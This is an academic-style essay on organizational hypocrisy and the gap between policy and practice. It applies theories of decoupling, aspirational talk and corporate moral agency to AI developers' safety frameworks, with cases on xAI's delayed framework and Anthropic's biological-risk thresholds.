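Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that demanding stricter rules, as outsiders usually do when they suspect that companies are ignoring a policy, can backfire. Wijen calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, identifying causes, and measuring results. Environmental protection and labor conditions in distant supply chains are opaque, while competitive sport is fairly transparent because a few rules and strict drug tests are enough to keep it fair.

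Opacity makes cheating easy, so the people who set standards write specific rules, apply them to everyone and penalize those who break them. They also teach every participant the same recommended practices. These measures improve compliance. But problems in an opaque field have many interacting causes and differ from place to place, so a uniform rule will suit some situations and harm others. It also prevents people who know the local situation from trying something better.

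Wijen's main example is a ban on child labor, which is clear and easy to enforce. Yet some small farmers told critics of the Fairtrade label that enforcing the ban could lower a family's income and so make it harder to send the children to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might work better to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling. Such a rule is harder to check and easier for employers to abuse. Wijen's central argument is that rigid rules reduce policy-practice decoupling but can increase means-ends decoupling, while flexible rules do the reverse. Wijen thinks standard-setters can soften this trade-off, but not remove it, by looking for side effects in advance, choosing members who share the goal and adapting some rules to local conditions. The article is theoretical and illustrates the trade-off without measuring it.

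Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, looked for companies that had achieved results. They compared two mining companies, a water company and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. They judged 13 social and environmental projects by whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought each had worked. In the three cases where managers claimed success but beneficiaries disagreed, the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

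The water company and one of the mining companies did much better than the other two. Their local managers learned about conditions around a particular site and adapted the company's practices to them. The less successful companies collected information centrally and used it to standardize practices. Their managers also tended to see social responsibility as a way to avoid risk, while some managers at the successful companies expected it to raise profits.

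Four companies are too few to establish that experimenting caused the better results. A tobacco company may struggle to benefit the public however it organizes its projects. The two mining companies make a fairer comparison, and they differed in the same way. Athanasopoulou and colleagues add that outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate than consistent procedures, so a company that experiments could more easily hide neglect.

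### A late framework and a disputed test

Both kinds of decoupling can occur in a developer's safety framework. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline, as Kyle Wiggers reported for TechCrunch in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). The company released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and the finished framework in August.

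From May to August, the company had not taken this promised step, which is how policy-practice decoupling appears to outsiders. The example is mild because the company did eventually publish its framework. But a framework is supposed to guide decisions about particular models, and this one came too late to guide a release in July.

Anthropic's handling of biological risk in November 2026 is a different case. Its framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could help people make known weapons, and the higher one if it could help them make new ones. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

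Here the developer took the step that its policy called for. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden improvement in advance. If he is right, this is means-ends decoupling. A threshold is meant to ensure that stronger safeguards are ready before a model becomes dangerous. A test might correctly classify every model that improves gradually and still miss the one that improves suddenly, for which the threshold matters most.

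Nobody has shown that the test would fail, but a good test and a bad one produce much the same results until a dangerous model arrives. This is opacity in Wijen's sense. Whether a model could help someone build a new weapon also depends on that person's skill, materials and equipment, and no one can safely check by letting people try.

Wijen's argument also suggests a problem with the obvious remedy, which is for a government to require every developer to run the same biology test before each release. Skipping the test would be easy to detect, but developers would have less reason to look for dangers it does not cover. If testers could instead change their methods as they learn, as the more successful companies did with their social projects, outsiders would have to work out whether a given change made the test better or just easier to pass.

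### The charge of safety washing

Critics accuse AI developers of "safety washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise concern for the environment to distract from their pollution. The strongest version of the charge does not assume that anyone is lying. A developer earns goodwill when it publishes a framework, well before outsiders can tell whether the framework restrains it. The developer usually writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results itself, and it can revise the text later. A loose framework may earn similar praise to a strict one while avoiding the months of delay that a strict one may cause. We should therefore expect many frameworks to be loose, even at companies where most people are sincere. Lawmakers who take the frameworks as a sign of responsibility may then see less need for binding rules.

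The incentive-plan studies make this argument more credible. Investors rewarded companies for plans that paid nobody, and companies with such plans were less likely to reform their boards. But the comparison is limited, because an incentive plan's main effect was to put chief executives' pay at risk, which they had a personal interest in avoiding. Nobody at an AI company benefits if its model helps a terrorist, though a developer may want to avoid the cost and delay of prevention. If the charge is right, the parts of a framework with the least substance should be those that would delay a release.

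Critics who accuse a company of safety washing are alleging policy-practice decoupling, in which a safety framework exists for display and does not govern what the company does. Good evidence would be a release that the framework should have blocked or a required test that the developer skipped. A record of never stopping a release is not enough, because perhaps no model has reached the framework's threshold for stopping one.

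Critics often support the charge of safety washing by pointing out that a developer's tests are weak. Weak tests are evidence of means-ends decoupling, but they do not show that the policy is only for display. Anthropic ran its biology assessment and reached a conclusion that an outside skeptic shared. A critic who calls this safety washing would need to show that the company knew the assessment was inadequate and presented it as adequate anyway. Without that evidence, the fair criticism is that the test may not protect people, which could be more dangerous than a little insincere publicity.

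### Telling an empty policy from an unfinished one

A developer might answer that any policy looks decoupled until the company has finished carrying it out. Haack and Schoeneborn similarly argue that a gap between policy and practice at any company may be temporary, because people need time to understand an unfamiliar policy and fit it into their work. Wijen (2015) agrees in his reply, *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, that a policy adopted for show can later become real. But he doubts that such gaps will close completely in opaque fields, because the people who set the rules and the companies that follow them often want different things.

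The objection is a good reason not to judge a policy in its first weeks, but it does not explain the results on executive pay. Westphal and Zajac checked for awards in later years and found that every company that made awards had made them when it adopted its plan, so the plans without awards were not slow to start. Delay does not explain the buyback results well either, because there is no obvious reason why slow companies would also have powerful chief executives and directors with ties to other companies that had neglected their plans.

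Outsiders can apply similar checks to a developer by asking whether it set a date, whether it explained a delay before or after missing the deadline, and whether it has assigned staff and money to the work. They can also look at which promises are late. A developer that is late with everything may just be disorganized, but if it publishes its principles on time and is late only with the rules that could delay a model, that looks more like decoupling. The xAI case is hard to classify because the company missed a date it had set itself but published three months later.

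Delay matters more for AI developers than for the companies in these studies. Westphal and Zajac could wait five years to see whether a company bought back its shares, and shareholders lost little in the meantime. A developer can release several models while its framework is still unfinished. Even if the delay is innocent, the policy doesn't protect the people exposed to those models.

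## The aspirational view: promises made early can change later conduct

Haack and Schoeneborn defended slow companies by arguing that people need time to put a policy into practice. A bolder defense is that announcing an ideal early helps bring the practice about. Its main proponents are Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who in 2013 coined the term "aspirational talk" for statements of ideals that an organization does not yet live up to. Such talk looks hypocritical to critics from the start. Some of these statements are openly about the future ("We aim for..."). Many others describe the company as if it already lived up to the ideal, because managers want to impress outsiders and motivate staff at the same time.

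If this defense is right, an AI developer that promises more caution than it practices may still benefit the public, because employees, reporters and lawmakers can quote the company's own standard and keep asking when the company will meet it.

### How a statement can be an act

The argument starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people often do things by speaking. A priest, for example, changes a couple's status by pronouncing them married. Austin distinguished the act a speaker performs in saying something from its effects on listeners. A company that publicly announces a recycling policy commits itself at that moment. Any increase in recycling that follows is an effect the company does not fully control.

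Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, complain that scholars who say "talk is action" tend to treat the two as the same thing. People who demand action on climate change are rarely asking for more talk. A wedding takes effect at once because everyone knows the ritual, but a corporate ideal may take years to carry out, and no ritual settles what would count as fulfilling it. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" is close to a promise, while "Sustainability remains an integral part of our objective and values" commits the company to very little that is specific, although some listeners will treat it as a promise.

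Austin's student John Searle made the speaker's sincerity one of the conditions for a proper speech act. Christensen and colleagues drop that condition. Outsiders can seldom tell what a spokesperson really thinks, and a statement can have effects even if it is insincere. For example, lawmakers can quote a chief executive who praised caution only to please them. Moral hypocrisy therefore matters much less on this view than it does to the companies' accusers.

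### The quarrel with Brunsson

Christensen and colleagues object that Brunsson's idea of reverse coupling replaces one simple causal story, that words lead to matching deeds, with its inverse. If he were right in general, talking about responsibility would make responsible conduct less likely, and critics should ask companies to keep quiet. They accept that reverse coupling sometimes happens, and they acknowledge that Brunsson allows for "unstable" hypocrisy, in which words gradually turn into deeds. But he considers hypocrisy mostly stable, and they think he gives up too early on the possibility that words will change conduct.

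The two sides disagree mainly about how audiences react to promises. Brunsson imagines an audience that is reassured, as with the gender equality council, while Christensen and colleagues imagine one that notices the gap between the company's words and conduct and starts pressing the company about it. Both reactions occur, so a promise's effect should depend on how easily its audience is satisfied. Incentive plans that paid no one were enough to satisfy the investors Westphal and Zajac studied. The result might have been different if those investors had asked whether any awards had been made.

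### Four ways of talking about a shortfall

A company that has not lived up to its words usually has to keep talking. Christensen and colleagues describe four ways of doing so, which they call aspiration, deferment, evasion and re-narration. The first two concern the future, and the other two concern the past.

Their examples of aspiration include "Beyond Petroleum", the slogan of BP's 2001 rebranding. It suggested that BP was moving away from oil, while the company kept its focus on fossil fuels. The slogan also led critics to produce caricatures and spoofs and increased pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels, effects the company cannot have wanted.

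In deferment, a company keeps the ideal but puts off acting on it. When Nike ran a campaign under the slogan "Equality should have no boundaries", critics replied that it paid its own workers unequally. Nike gave large grants to promote equality in local communities, and its chief executive promised to review salaries and bonuses, but the company did not equalize pay at once. Christensen and colleagues call the grants displaced action because they promoted equality outside the company rather than in its own pay.

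Evasion means distancing oneself from an awkward past. For example, the Danish company FLSmidth ran an asbestos mine in Cyprus from 1936 to 1986 and, according to later research, never told its workers that the job might give them cancer. Management responded that the company had followed the law at the time.

A company re-narrates its past when it retells it in a more flattering way. In 2010, critics attacked Nestlé over forest destruction linked to its purchases of Indonesian palm oil. Nestlé wrote on its Facebook page that it "shared the deep concern" about the threat to the rainforests, and mentioned its recent commitment to use certified palm oil by 2015. Nestlé thus presented itself as a worried onlooker, although it was buying the palm oil. Critics took the post as further evidence of hypocrisy.

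Christensen and colleagues see some hope in all four, because a company that explains itself is admitting that a standard applies to it. This is convincing for aspiration and deferment, since Nike's critics could hold it to its own slogan and ask for the results of the pay review. It is much less convincing for evasion, because FLSmidth conceded nothing that anyone could use against it later when it appealed to the old law. Christensen and colleagues themselves suspect that evasion works best for a company when nobody notices it.

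### When talk leads to action

Their two papers describe several conditions that make follow-through more likely. Someone with recognized authority has to state the aspiration in public, since a private intention binds nobody. Outsiders should also be able to see the gap between the words and current practice, because they have little reason to mobilize around an ideal the company already seems to meet. They then have to keep up the pressure, and employees who want to be proud of their workplace can add to it from inside.

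Precision also matters, but mainly once a company is supposed to be acting on an ideal. While the company is still working out what the ideal would require, vague language lets people with different interests agree to it and lets staff try out ideas without having to deliver on each one. Later, the same vagueness lets the company claim that whatever it has done is what it meant. Altman's September 2026 call for slower progress gives critics almost nothing to check, whereas anyone can check Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators, made the same month, by asking them whether they have their badges and laptops. On this view, Anthropic's promise is more likely to change what the company does.

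Christensen and colleagues propose a kind of bargain. Outsiders would tolerate what currently looks like hypocrisy, and in return the company would document every step it takes towards the ideal, including those that fail. The two sides would also negotiate how long the change may reasonably take. Outsiders would find this difficult because they would have to be patient and suspicious at once. The company would have the harder task of publishing a record of its failures for people who already distrust it.

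Repetition can weaken this effect. When many companies make increasingly grand claims, audiences grow bored or disillusioned and stop expecting new announcements to matter. *Talk-action Dynamics* calls this aspirational inflation. AI developers are particularly at risk because their leaders have warned of danger so often that a new warning may no longer lead anyone to ask for action.

### Evidence from a government agency, banks and Shell

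The sociologist András Tilcsik documented the clearest case of recoupling, in which an organization closes an earlier gap between its policy and its practice. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes several years of budgeting at a post-communist government agency. The agency adopted a formal, rule-based method of allocating money because outsiders expected one, but its managers kept dividing the money as before. To make it look as though the agency used the new method, they hired people who were trained in it and believed in it. As these employees grew in number and influence, the agency began to budget by the new rules.

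The empty policy created jobs, the jobs attracted people who believed in the policy, and those people eventually gained enough power to carry it out. Something similar could happen at an AI developer that sets up a safety team mainly to reassure lawmakers, if the team's members stay and rise to positions with decision-making power. It wouldn't happen if they left in frustration or the company kept them away from decisions about models.

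Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the accounts people gave of the Equator Principles as banks adopted them. Under this voluntary standard, banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects before financing them. According to Christensen and colleagues, the study found that banks talked themselves into "moral entrapment". Once a bank had publicly accepted the principles, activists, journalists and its own employees quoted them back to it, and it had to take corrective measures. Managers who used the new language also came to see their own role differently, a process the study calls creeping commitment. On this evidence, the decoupling of the banks' words from their actions was temporary.

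Livesey and Graham (2007) reached a similar conclusion in their study of Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell adopted the language of sustainable development before its conduct matched it. The language drew the company into discussions with its critics, and Shell eventually revised some of its practices and its understanding of its own role in environmental problems. Although the earlier talk may have changed how Shell dealt with its critics, it remained an oil company. More than a decade later, Christensen and colleagues cited Shell's talk of "Net Zero Emissions" as an example of an aspiration that seemed inconsistent with its business model.

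Smaller studies suggest the same. Food companies in Ireland worried about failing to live up to their claims, and Koep (2017) thought this pushed them to work harder. At the hearing-aid maker Oticon, employees came to believe in a new organizational structure by repeatedly answering reporters' questions about it.

These cases show that talk can lead to action, but not how often. Researchers who want to explain a change look for an organization that changed, and none of these cases includes a matched group of organizations that said nothing. Shell might have revised its practices anyway under the same pressure from campaigners. Westphal and Zajac's work on incentive plans did include such a comparison, and its results support Brunsson's view.

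### Fairfax's defense of corporate hypocrisy

The legal scholar Lisa Fairfax goes further than Christensen and colleagues. In *For Corporate Hypocrisy* (2025), she argues that a company's hypocrisy can itself be useful, and that people would see this more easily if they stopped using the word "hypocrisy" for four different things.

| Type | Why words and conduct differ | Example | What the company should do |
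|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The company's past contradicts what it says now | ExxonMobil commits to act on climate after decades of questioning climate change | Acknowledge and redress the past, then plan and commit to future action |
| Misaligned | The company has not worked out what its words require, or people disagree about it | Starbucks backs Black Lives Matter but bars staff from wearing the slogan | Identify the actions that would match and review current practices |
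| Siloed | The speaker does not know what colleagues are doing | Google opposes a law while one of its policy managers attends a meeting to support it | Improve internal reporting and have the board oversee it |
| Pure | The speaker knows the words are false and has no plan to change | AT&T, at first glance: it supports voting rights while funding sponsors of restrictive voting laws | Admit the inconsistency, then plan and commit to change |

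Fairfax judges pure hypocrisy most harshly, since it is close to lying and can amount to securities fraud. Courts often dismiss these fraud claims because they regard vague corporate statements as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on. That defense becomes harder to use as companies' statements become more specific.

The types are useful because they call for different remedies. Shaming a chief executive will do little about a contradiction that nobody at the top knew of. But outsiders seldom know enough to tell the types apart. AT&T at first looks like a pure hypocrite, but when challenged it said that it supported politicians for many reasons and did not share all their positions. Elsewhere, Fairfax uses AT&T as an example of misalignment, which results from trade-offs between business and social aims. Which description fits depends on what AT&T's executives knew and intended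 when they spoke.

Fairfax argues that hypocrisy has several benefits. A company that pretends to hold a value shows what it believes the public wants, so even false claims are evidence of a social consensus and help to spread it. When somebody exposes the contradiction, people learn what the company really does and can decide whether to buy from it or work for it. Exposure can also change conduct. Starbucks reversed its dress code, and Amazon conceded that accusations from employees and others had prompted it to increase its climate commitments. Critics could not use a charge of hypocrisy to press a company that openly admitted it did not care about the climate.

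Most of these benefits come from exposure, and Fairfax acknowledges that exposure takes money and motivation and may never happen. Until it does, a hypocritical company has a good reputation it has not earned and may use it to avoid regulation, and these harms have to be weighed against the benefits. Her examples are also companies that gave way, often when they had little to lose. Letting baristas wear a slogan is a much smaller concession than cutting off useful politicians would have been for AT&T.

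### The fear of being called a hypocrite

Fairfax's warning about silence does not depend on those larger claims. If every gap between words and conduct brings contempt, a company's easiest response is to say less. She cites a 2022 report in which a quarter of 1,200 companies that had spoken publicly about climate said they would no longer publicize their science-based emissions targets, a practice known as "green hushing". A company that keeps its target secret may still meet it, but outsiders can't use the target to press the company or notice if the company drops it. Fairfax found in earlier research that companies that issued no statement on racial equity were unlikely to change their practices. That fits the aspirational view, although companies that already intended to change may have been more willing to speak.

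She therefore asks critics to give companies some "grace", especially those trying to leave a bad record behind. She also warns about accusers who don't care about the standard they invoke. Someone who denies climate change can still call a company a climate hypocrite, hoping it will give up its climate efforts. AI developers face such critics too. An opponent of all AI regulation has reason to attack a company's inconsistent safety record if the attack discredits the case for rules.

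But a company can state an ideal while admitting that it falls short, so Fairfax is wrong to treat silence as the only real alternative to hypocrisy. She gives examples herself, such as the clothing company H&M, whose statement on racial equity acknowledged past mistakes, and she cites research suggesting that people judge companies less harshly when they admit failures. Meyer and Rowan's view that open admission would destroy an organization's legitimacy now looks too pessimistic. An honest statement gives critics the same standard to quote as a hypocritical one would, without deceiving anyone. Aspirations can therefore be valuable without hypocrisy, and the evidence supports only the value of aspirations.

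### Cocoa, and how long an aspiration may last

Chocolate makers are a hard case for the aspirational view. Christensen and colleagues note that Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and the Danish company Toms have all declared support for ending child slavery, yet documentaries and studies show that cheap cocoa from West Africa still depends on child labor. In the Harkin–Engel Protocol of 2001, large chocolate makers promised to tackle the worst forms of child labor in cocoa growing, but they missed the first deadline, in 2005.

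Nearly all the conditions for follow-through were present. Senior people at well-known companies made the commitments in public, the first deadline was specific, and campaigners and film-makers kept the subject in public view for years. One explanation for the failure is that the promises reassured governments and customers, which reduced the pressure for anything stronger, as Brunsson would expect. Another is that the companies tried but the problem proved too difficult, since poor families rely on their children's work. Christensen and colleagues accept that reverse coupling is a risk when the action is complex and lies far in the future. They ask how long outsiders should tolerate a gap but give no number, so a defender can respond to any failure by saying that the promise needs more time.

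The question is more urgent for AI developers. If a company takes three years to put a publicly promised safeguard into routine use and releases a markedly stronger model every six months, it will release five or six generations of models without that safeguard. A delay in the cocoa trade prolongs a harm that people already understand, but with AI the danger may grow during the delay, and the safeguard may suit a model that the company has already retired.

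Public scrutiny of AI developers also comes quickly, which gives the aspirational view a little support. Sacks's dare followed the September 2026 statements almost at once, and because xAI had named a date for its framework, a reporter noticed that it was late. We can't tell whether the attention sped up the framework's publication. But pressure can speed up the publication of a document much more easily than it can speed up research on a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

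A developer can reduce the problem by tying its promise to capabilities rather than a date, as many safety frameworks do. Slow progress on a safeguard then delays the model instead of leaving people unprotected. This works only if the company keeps to the condition once a model is ready for release, when changing it would be most profitable.

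## The view that a company can itself be a moral hypocrite

When a developer drops a safety condition just as a model is ready for sale, critics may accuse it of moral hypocrisy. They usually mean the company, not any one employee. Several philosophers hold that organized groups can believe, assert and deceive in their own right. If they are right, a company might be a hypocrite in much the same sense as a person. The accusation could also be a figure of speech, since a company has no brain or feelings of the ordinary kind.

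### What makes a person a hypocrite

Inconsistency alone does not make someone a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein's *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) mentions a dieter who praises the Atkins diet for weeks and then eats a chocolate cake, which looks more like weakness than hypocrisy. Philosophers have proposed three main accounts of what else hypocrisy requires.

On the traditional account, hypocrites pretend to have standards or motives they lack so that others will think better of them. The word "hypocrisy" comes from a Greek verb that could mean playing a part on the stage, as Crisp and Cowton explain in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (1994). The usual example is Molière's Tartuffe, who fakes piety to improve his social position and seduce his benefactor's wife. Philosophers disagree about whether a hypocrite must intend to mislead anyone, and some hold that people who have deceived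 themselves can also be hypocrites.

Another answer is that hypocrites exempt themselves from blame. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* criticizes Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller's version of this view. They hold that a person is a hypocrite about a moral norm if and only if she is blameworthy for breaking it and has a "differential blaming disposition", meaning that she is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking it and has no good reason for the difference. The biblical King David fits this description. He was indignant about a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb, although he had taken another man's wife and caused the husband's death. His anger was genuine, so he was not pretending. R. Jay Wallace, who defends a similar account, thinks such people do wrong because they treat their own interest in escaping blame as more important than everyone else's.

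Crisp and Cowton propose that hypocrites fail to take morality seriously. Someone might sincerely praise honesty but never ask what it would require. This person need not be lying or blaming anybody.

| Account | What the hypocrite expresses | What the hypocrite believes or cares about | Is intent to mislead necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretence | Commitment to a standard | Lacks that commitment | Usually, though some versions allow self-deception |
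| Self-exemption | Blame, open or private, of others who break a standard | Applies the standard to others but not to their own conduct | No |
| Moral seriousness | Moral claims of any kind | Cares too little about morality to live by them | No |

Each account has trouble with some cases. Tartuffe only pretends to blame people, so he may not count as a hypocrite on the self-exemption account. A preacher who condemns a sexual act, secretly commits it and then torments himself about it would not count either. A father who hides his smoking from his children while warning them against it may take morality very seriously. The central figure in Lynch and Fisher's *Pure Hypocrisy* is a hypocrite who is sincere and morally serious "all the way down".

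Isserow and Klein respond that there are many ways to be a hypocrite, but that all hypocrites have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch, usually between their judgments and their actions. A moral authority is someone whose judgments about right and wrong a community takes especially seriously, which puts them in a position to criticize others. Isserow and Klein extend this account to groups without first deciding whether groups have minds. They suggest that calling the United States hypocritical about foreign policy mainly means that nobody should take its high-handed pronouncements on the subject seriously.

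People who say that an AI developer pretends to care about safety, or excuses itself from rules it applies to its rivals, are making a claim about what the company believes and intends. This assumes that a company can have beliefs and intentions.

### Which acts and statements belong to the company

The philosopher Peter French distinguished two kinds of group, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. An aggregate is a loose collection of people, such as a crowd at a car accident. If it does harm, the blame falls on its members as individuals. A conglomerate, such as a university or a large company, has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and it remains the same organization as people come and go. French thought a conglomerate could be responsible as a whole.

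His argument depends on what he called a Corporate Internal Decision structure, the set of procedures through which an organization decides what to do. As Rich (2016) summarizes the idea in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, when people act according to those procedures, we can correctly redescribe what they do as an act of the company. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer makes a new model public. The company released the model if the right committee approved the release, but not if the engineer leaked it, even though the engineer may have typed the same commands in both cases.

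*Group Assertions and Group Lies* uses the term "proxy assertion" for a statement that a spokesperson makes on a group's behalf. The spokesperson needs the authority to make that particular statement on that occasion. A lawyer for a car company may be free to improvise answers about a lawsuit but have no authority to discuss the company's financial plans.

Hypocrisy requires the inconsistent words and actions to belong to the same agent. The employees who signed the 2026 statement on tools for slowing AI development were speaking for themselves, so their employers did not contradict it by releasing new models. When a chief executive calls for a slowdown in an official announcement, the company has made the call too. An essay on a chief executive's personal website is harder to classify, especially if company staff helped write it and the press office circulated it.

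### A board that contradicts itself

French's structure identifies the company's acts, but a skeptic might say that the company's beliefs are just its members' beliefs added together. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, for example, held that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do.

An invented example shows the problem with this. Three directors of an AI developer vote on whether frontier training is dangerous, whether the company would reduce the danger by stopping, and whether it should stop. They all agree that it should stop if and only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes.

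| Director | Frontier training is dangerous | Our stopping would reduce the danger | We should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. B thinks the danger is real but that rivals would carry on regardless. C thinks the risk is too small to count as dangerous, though stopping would reduce it further. Yet the board as a whole has affirmed both reasons for stopping and then voted not to stop, which philosophers call a discursive dilemma.

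The board can avoid the contradiction in several ways. It could vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion they imply, but then the company would stop even though two of its three directors think it should continue. It could keep the decision to continue and overrule the majority on one of the reasons, for instance by officially holding that frontier training is not dangerous. It could also vote only on whether to stop, but then it would have no agreed view of the danger to give lawmakers or its own staff.

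Better voting rules would not remove the problem. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit studied procedures for judging connected questions that accept any consistent set of votes, treat all members equally, and always produce complete and consistent judgments. They proved that, roughly, no such procedure can settle every question just from how the members voted on it. To be consistent, a group must sometimes depart from what its members think.

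Pettit takes this to show that a well-organized group is a group agent, meaning an agent distinct from its members. One of his own examples goes further than the board's vote, because the group's decision is one that every member opposes. Three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each question gets a yes from two of the three, but each employee says no to one question and so opposes the sacrifice. The procedure still commits the company to it. If their families complain that this is unfair, no individual employee seems to be the right person to blame.

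The AI developer's board is inconsistent, but that does not yet make the company a hypocrite. No director pretended to hold a view, and if the board announced that frontier training is dangerous, it would be accurately reporting how its members voted. The board has not blamed another company for training frontier models. Its contradiction might be an oversight that the directors would correct if somebody pointed it out. Similarly, a person who discovers that three of her opinions are inconsistent has been confused but not hypocritical.

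The vote is not an example of organizational hypocrisy in Brunsson's sense either, because it does not depend on outside demands. These directors could contradict themselves even if they had no investors, customers or governments to please.

Suppose B notices the contradiction and tells the other directors. If they reopen the question, they are correcting a mistake. But suppose they agree to publicize their finding that frontier training is dangerous, because safety advocates will like it, and to keep quiet about their vote to continue, so that people will assume the company is slowing down. Then they have begun to pretend. The votes are the same in both cases, so the hypocrisy comes from how the directors use them.

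### When it is fair to blame a company

Being an agent does not make something blameworthy. Pettit describes a simple robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It has a goal and acts on information, so he counts it as an agent, but nobody would resent it for knocking a cylinder to the floor.

In 2007, Pettit proposed three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to understand and judge their value, and have enough control to choose based on that judgment. List and Pettit later restated these conditions for groups, as de Haan (2022) reports in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*.

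An AI developer deciding whether to release a model easily meets the first condition. It can meet the second because its members can make moral judgments and put them forward for the company to consider. For example, a safety researcher could write that a release would expose the public to an unjustified risk, and a committee could vote on that claim as it would on a budget.

A company's control over what it does is harder to establish, because some person carries out each of its actions and could have refused. This seems to leave nothing for the company to control. Pettit answers by comparing the company to a closed flask of boiling water. One particular molecule cracks the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would, and both help to explain the break. Similarly, a company can arrange its roles and instructions so that if one manager refuses to release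 a model, another will do it. The manager who releases it is responsible for doing so, and the company is responsible for ensuring that somebody would.

Philosophers who think that only individual people can reason or be guilty reject this answer. Pettit argues on practical grounds that blaming only individuals can leave some of the responsibility for a harm unassigned. Each employee may have been under pressure or may not have known how their small task contributed to the harm. If companies could not be blamed, people could also set up organizations to do harm without anyone having to answer for it.

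De Haan points out that a company might lose its ability to respond to moral reasons by reorganizing itself. An AI developer could, for example, abolish every channel through which staff can raise moral objections and allow its release committee to discuss only cost and performance. It might then fail Pettit's second condition. De Haan argues that the company does not escape blame permanently, because it can always restore its moral abilities and then answer for its decision to disable them. While the channels were closed, it would be more accurate to accuse the company of no longer taking morality seriously than to call it a hypocrite.

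On the self-exemption account, a company must also be able to blame others. On one common view, blame includes an emotion such as resentment. Isserow and Klein doubt that companies obviously have such attitudes. Rich argues that they do, because members' emotions can add up to an emotional state of the group. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, ask instead whether a company can recognize the authority that it and other moral agents have in relation to one another. A company that formally accuses a rival of breaking a shared standard and demands an explanation seems able to do that, whether or not it feels anything. Such accusations are probably close enough to blame to support a charge of hypocrisy.

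### How a company can lie

A company that pretends must believe one thing and convey another. This raises a problem for a popular theory that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as its view, even if no member believes it privately.

*Group belief* (Oxford University Press) includes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection to the theory that a group believes whatever its members agree to treat as its view. In a slightly fictionalized example, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company states this position in its advertisements and defends it against critics. According to the theory, Philip Morris believes its advertisements and so is not lying.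 Lackey thinks the company is obviously lying and that the theory must therefore be wrong.

Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes Lackey's definition, on which a group lies to someone if and only if it states something to that person, believes that it is false, and intends by stating it to be deceptive about whether it is true. A group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members, the people with the authority to decide about the matter, believe it, and their reasons for believing it, taken together, are not substantially incoherent.

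Two of the three directors believe that frontier training is dangerous. On Lackey's account, unless their reasons clash, the company believes it too and is not lying when it says so. B and C believe that the company should not stop, B because stopping would be useless and C because there is not enough danger. These reasons are compatible, so the company seems to believe this as well. Each of its statements is honest even though its beliefs do not fit together.

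Large companies are usually more divided than this. Hormio discusses the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. Hormio argues that even if a spokesperson in this position is sincere, the organization can still be lying, and proposes two conditions for an honest group statement. It should not conflict with what the group knows, or with the beliefs of the members who deal with the subject, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have formed its position in good faith.

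These conditions apply well to AI developers, because the people who announce a model are rarely the ones who tested it. Suppose a chief executive says a new model is safe while the company's safety team has reported that it is not. On Hormio's account, even if the chief executive never read the report, the company's statement is not honest unless the company explains why it set aside its own experts' findings. This makes it harder for a company to protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant.

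A company can also pretend without lying. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* describes a hypothetical e-cigarette maker that discovers that its batteries can explode. It advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true, and customers conclude that the product is safe, as the company intended. An AI developer could do the same by announcing that a model had passed every test in its safety framework without mentioning that the developer had just removed the hardest one. This would count as hypocrisy under the pretence account, since Tartuffe would still be a hypocrite if he had deceived people without saying anything false.

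Philosophers also use the word "bullshit" for a kind of carelessness about truth. Hormio, following Lackey, says that a liar responds to the facts by denying them, while a bullshitter disregards them and says whatever serves a purpose. Communications staff may not be lying for the company if they write that safety "guides everything we do" because such statements are customary, without asking anyone whether it does. But if nobody at the company cares whether the sentence is true, the company is not taking its own moral claims seriously.

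### When an AI developer would be a hypocrite

Outsiders cannot ask a company to introspect, so they need another way to tell what it values. Rozeboom (2025) proposes in *Corporate Sincerity* that a company is sincere when the values its words or actions are meant to express actually guide what it says or does. One example is the US retailer Hobby Lobby, which asked for a religious exemption from a rule on employees' health insurance. Critics who doubted its sincerity pointed out that it had smuggled historical artifacts from Iraq, although the Bible forbids theft. Its defenders replied that it had long closed all its shops on Sundays. The closures are good evidence because they cost the company sales. Similarly, an AI developer's safety commitments are more credible if they have led it to turn down a chance to make money.

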